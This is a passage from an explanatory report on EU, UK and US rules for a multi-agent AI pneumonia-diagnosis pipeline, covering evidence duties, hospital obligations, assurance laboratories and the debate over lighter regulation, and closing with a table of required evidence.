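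These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. A version of the pipeline that decides which patients doctors see first could therefore face the earlier date. Device law, including its rules on clinical evidence and incident reports, applies throughout.

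The AI Act also lets a system that continues to learn after launch change without a new assessment, provided the developer specified the changes and the notified body assessed them at the start. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to stop applying the Act's high-risk requirements directly to medical devices, so these rules may change.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain, mostly under regulations from 2002. It has been testing AI products with their developers in a programme called AI Airlock, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed their plans at a conference in Boston in October. Until new rules arrive,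 developers have to fit multi-agent pipelines into the existing regulations.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) standard DCB0129 applies to organisations that develop health software, and DCB0160 applies to those that put it into use. Both require the organisation to have a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. The standards apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so the text-only clinic version, which could escape FDA review, would still need a hazard log and safety case from both its developer and the NHS hospital using it.

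The standards cover risk management, so they leave the choice of tests to the developer and the hospital. The third hazard in the earlier table, a doctor mistaking "3 of 3" for three separate checks, goes into the log only if somebody thinks of it. If it is logged, the safety officer has to explain what reduces the risk and could ask for contagion results.

### What hospitals must do, and what they may choose to do

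Hospitals in the United States have fewer duties specific to AI. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. If it may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer. These duties apply only if the pipeline is a device. Under federal anti-discrimination rules from 2024, hospitals that receive federal money must also make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by their decision support tools. The results for different patient groups would serve as evidence for this requirement.

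A hospital may get some information through its record software. Alu and colleagues describe a 2023 federal rule, HTI-1, that requires certified products to give users information about an algorithm's inputs, purpose, performance and fairness. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping much of this, so a hospital should check what still applies and put its own demands in the contract. It has a financial reason to do so, since liability for malfunctions and misread results will probably remain a key issue whether or not a product needs FDA review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

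The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals don't lose accreditation for ignoring it. It recommends that they set up governance for AI, protect data, tell patients about the use of AI, check for bias, monitor quality, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. This is a reasonable list for a hospital that has no AI policy, but it doesn't specify how many cases to review for monitoring, and it doesn't cover messages between agents.

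The dispute over assurance laboratories is about who should test health AI. In late 2023, researchers and federal officials proposed a national network of laboratories to do this, and CHAI began to organise one. Small hospitals rarely have the staff or data to test a product well, and shared laboratories could save each hospital from repeating the same work. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies and health systems within CHAI could judge their smaller competitors. Another objection is that a laboratory can't show how a product will perform with a particular hospital's patients and staff.

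Both objections have some force, but they apply more to some of the tests a pipeline needs than to others. Whether the internal-medicine agent copies its peers depends mainly on the models, prompts and message routes, so a laboratory with access to those could measure it once for many hospitals. Accuracy for local patients and the screen's effect on doctors need testing on site. The conflict of interest remains in either case. The FDA has now reopened the question by asking whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks or judge results. Its discussion paper proposes that judges be independent of both the developer and the model's supplier, even when the judge is a language model.

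### Lighter rules or stricter ones

The case for lighter rules starts with the harm that delay can do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model suppliers, supports the two-scale idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that poor calibration could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Innolitics, which advises device companies, argues that a study before launch measures one frozen version and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring finds failures nobody predicted.

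Cooley objects more narrowly that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is weak support for a rule that brings so much emergency software under regulation. The trial by Qazi and colleagues now provides better evidence, since planted errors in a language model's advice clearly lowered the scores of doctors with AI training. The FDA's more specific claim, that urgency makes the bias worse, still needs a good test with current tools.

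Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, though they agree it was often too cautious about low-risk software. Their concern is that a risk score or likely diagnosis can mislead a doctor if nobody has validated it properly. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also sees a gap in the discussion paper, which doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements that determine their pass marks.

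Testing less before launch and monitoring more afterwards, as proposed, can also harm patients. In the earlier invented example, the pipeline made about 62 severe errors before reviewers could tell that the rate had doubled. Lenz says that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade in practice, and that some of the agency's monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The argument about delay would be stronger if trials had shown that these tools improve patients' health, which the trials at Penda Health have not yet done.

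A test of agent interaction would be a modest addition to either approach. With 100 cases, two conditions and five repeats, the paired test needs 1,000 answers from each agent and puts no patient at risk. Three specialist agents would need to produce 3,000 answers in total, which a developer can collect in a day or so. Clinicians would have to decide the correct answers, but they already have to do that for the accuracy test. The argument for requiring less evidence is most convincing for tools like the clinic version, which lists options for a doctor with time to check them, but it is a weak reason to leave out a test that takes so little work.

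### The evidence for the pneumonia pipeline

The table assumes that the pipeline still includes the X-ray, which makes it a device in all three jurisdictions. None of the rules above explicitly requires testing how agents interact, so the last column gives the nearest requirement where one exists.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it | Who asks for it | Does a present rule require tests of interaction between agents? |
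|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is accurate, including for patients with heart failure | Results on separate patients, by group, with severe errors listed | Developer, then the hospital on its own patients | FDA, notified body, MHRA rules | No. Tests of the final output can satisfy the rules |
| A sign of sepsis reaches the doctor | Planted signs, code review, test with doctors | Developer and hospital | Device regulators, NHS safety standards | No. A hazard log may lead to such a test |
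| "3 of 3" means three independent checks | Contagion, private re-query, error rate of unanimous answers | Independent auditor with access to the traces | Nobody by name; a hospital can ask in its contract | No. The AI Act's robustness duty comes closest, from August 2028 |
| Doctors can recognise and reject wrong advice | Test with planted unanimous errors | Hospital and developer | FDA, through usability evidence; the AI Act from August 2028 | No. These rules concern people and software |
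| Updates don't make the pipeline less safe | Change plan, repeat tests, full audit after a new model | Developer | FDA, notified body | Only if the developer's authorised change plan includes them |
| Investigators can reconstruct an incident | Complete trace, with first answers and versions | Developer and hospital | The AI Act from August 2028; the hospital's contract before then | No. The logging duty doesn't specify messages between agents |
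| The pipeline stays safe in use | Random sample of live cases, incident reports | Hospital and developer | Device regulators for incidents; Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, voluntarily | No |
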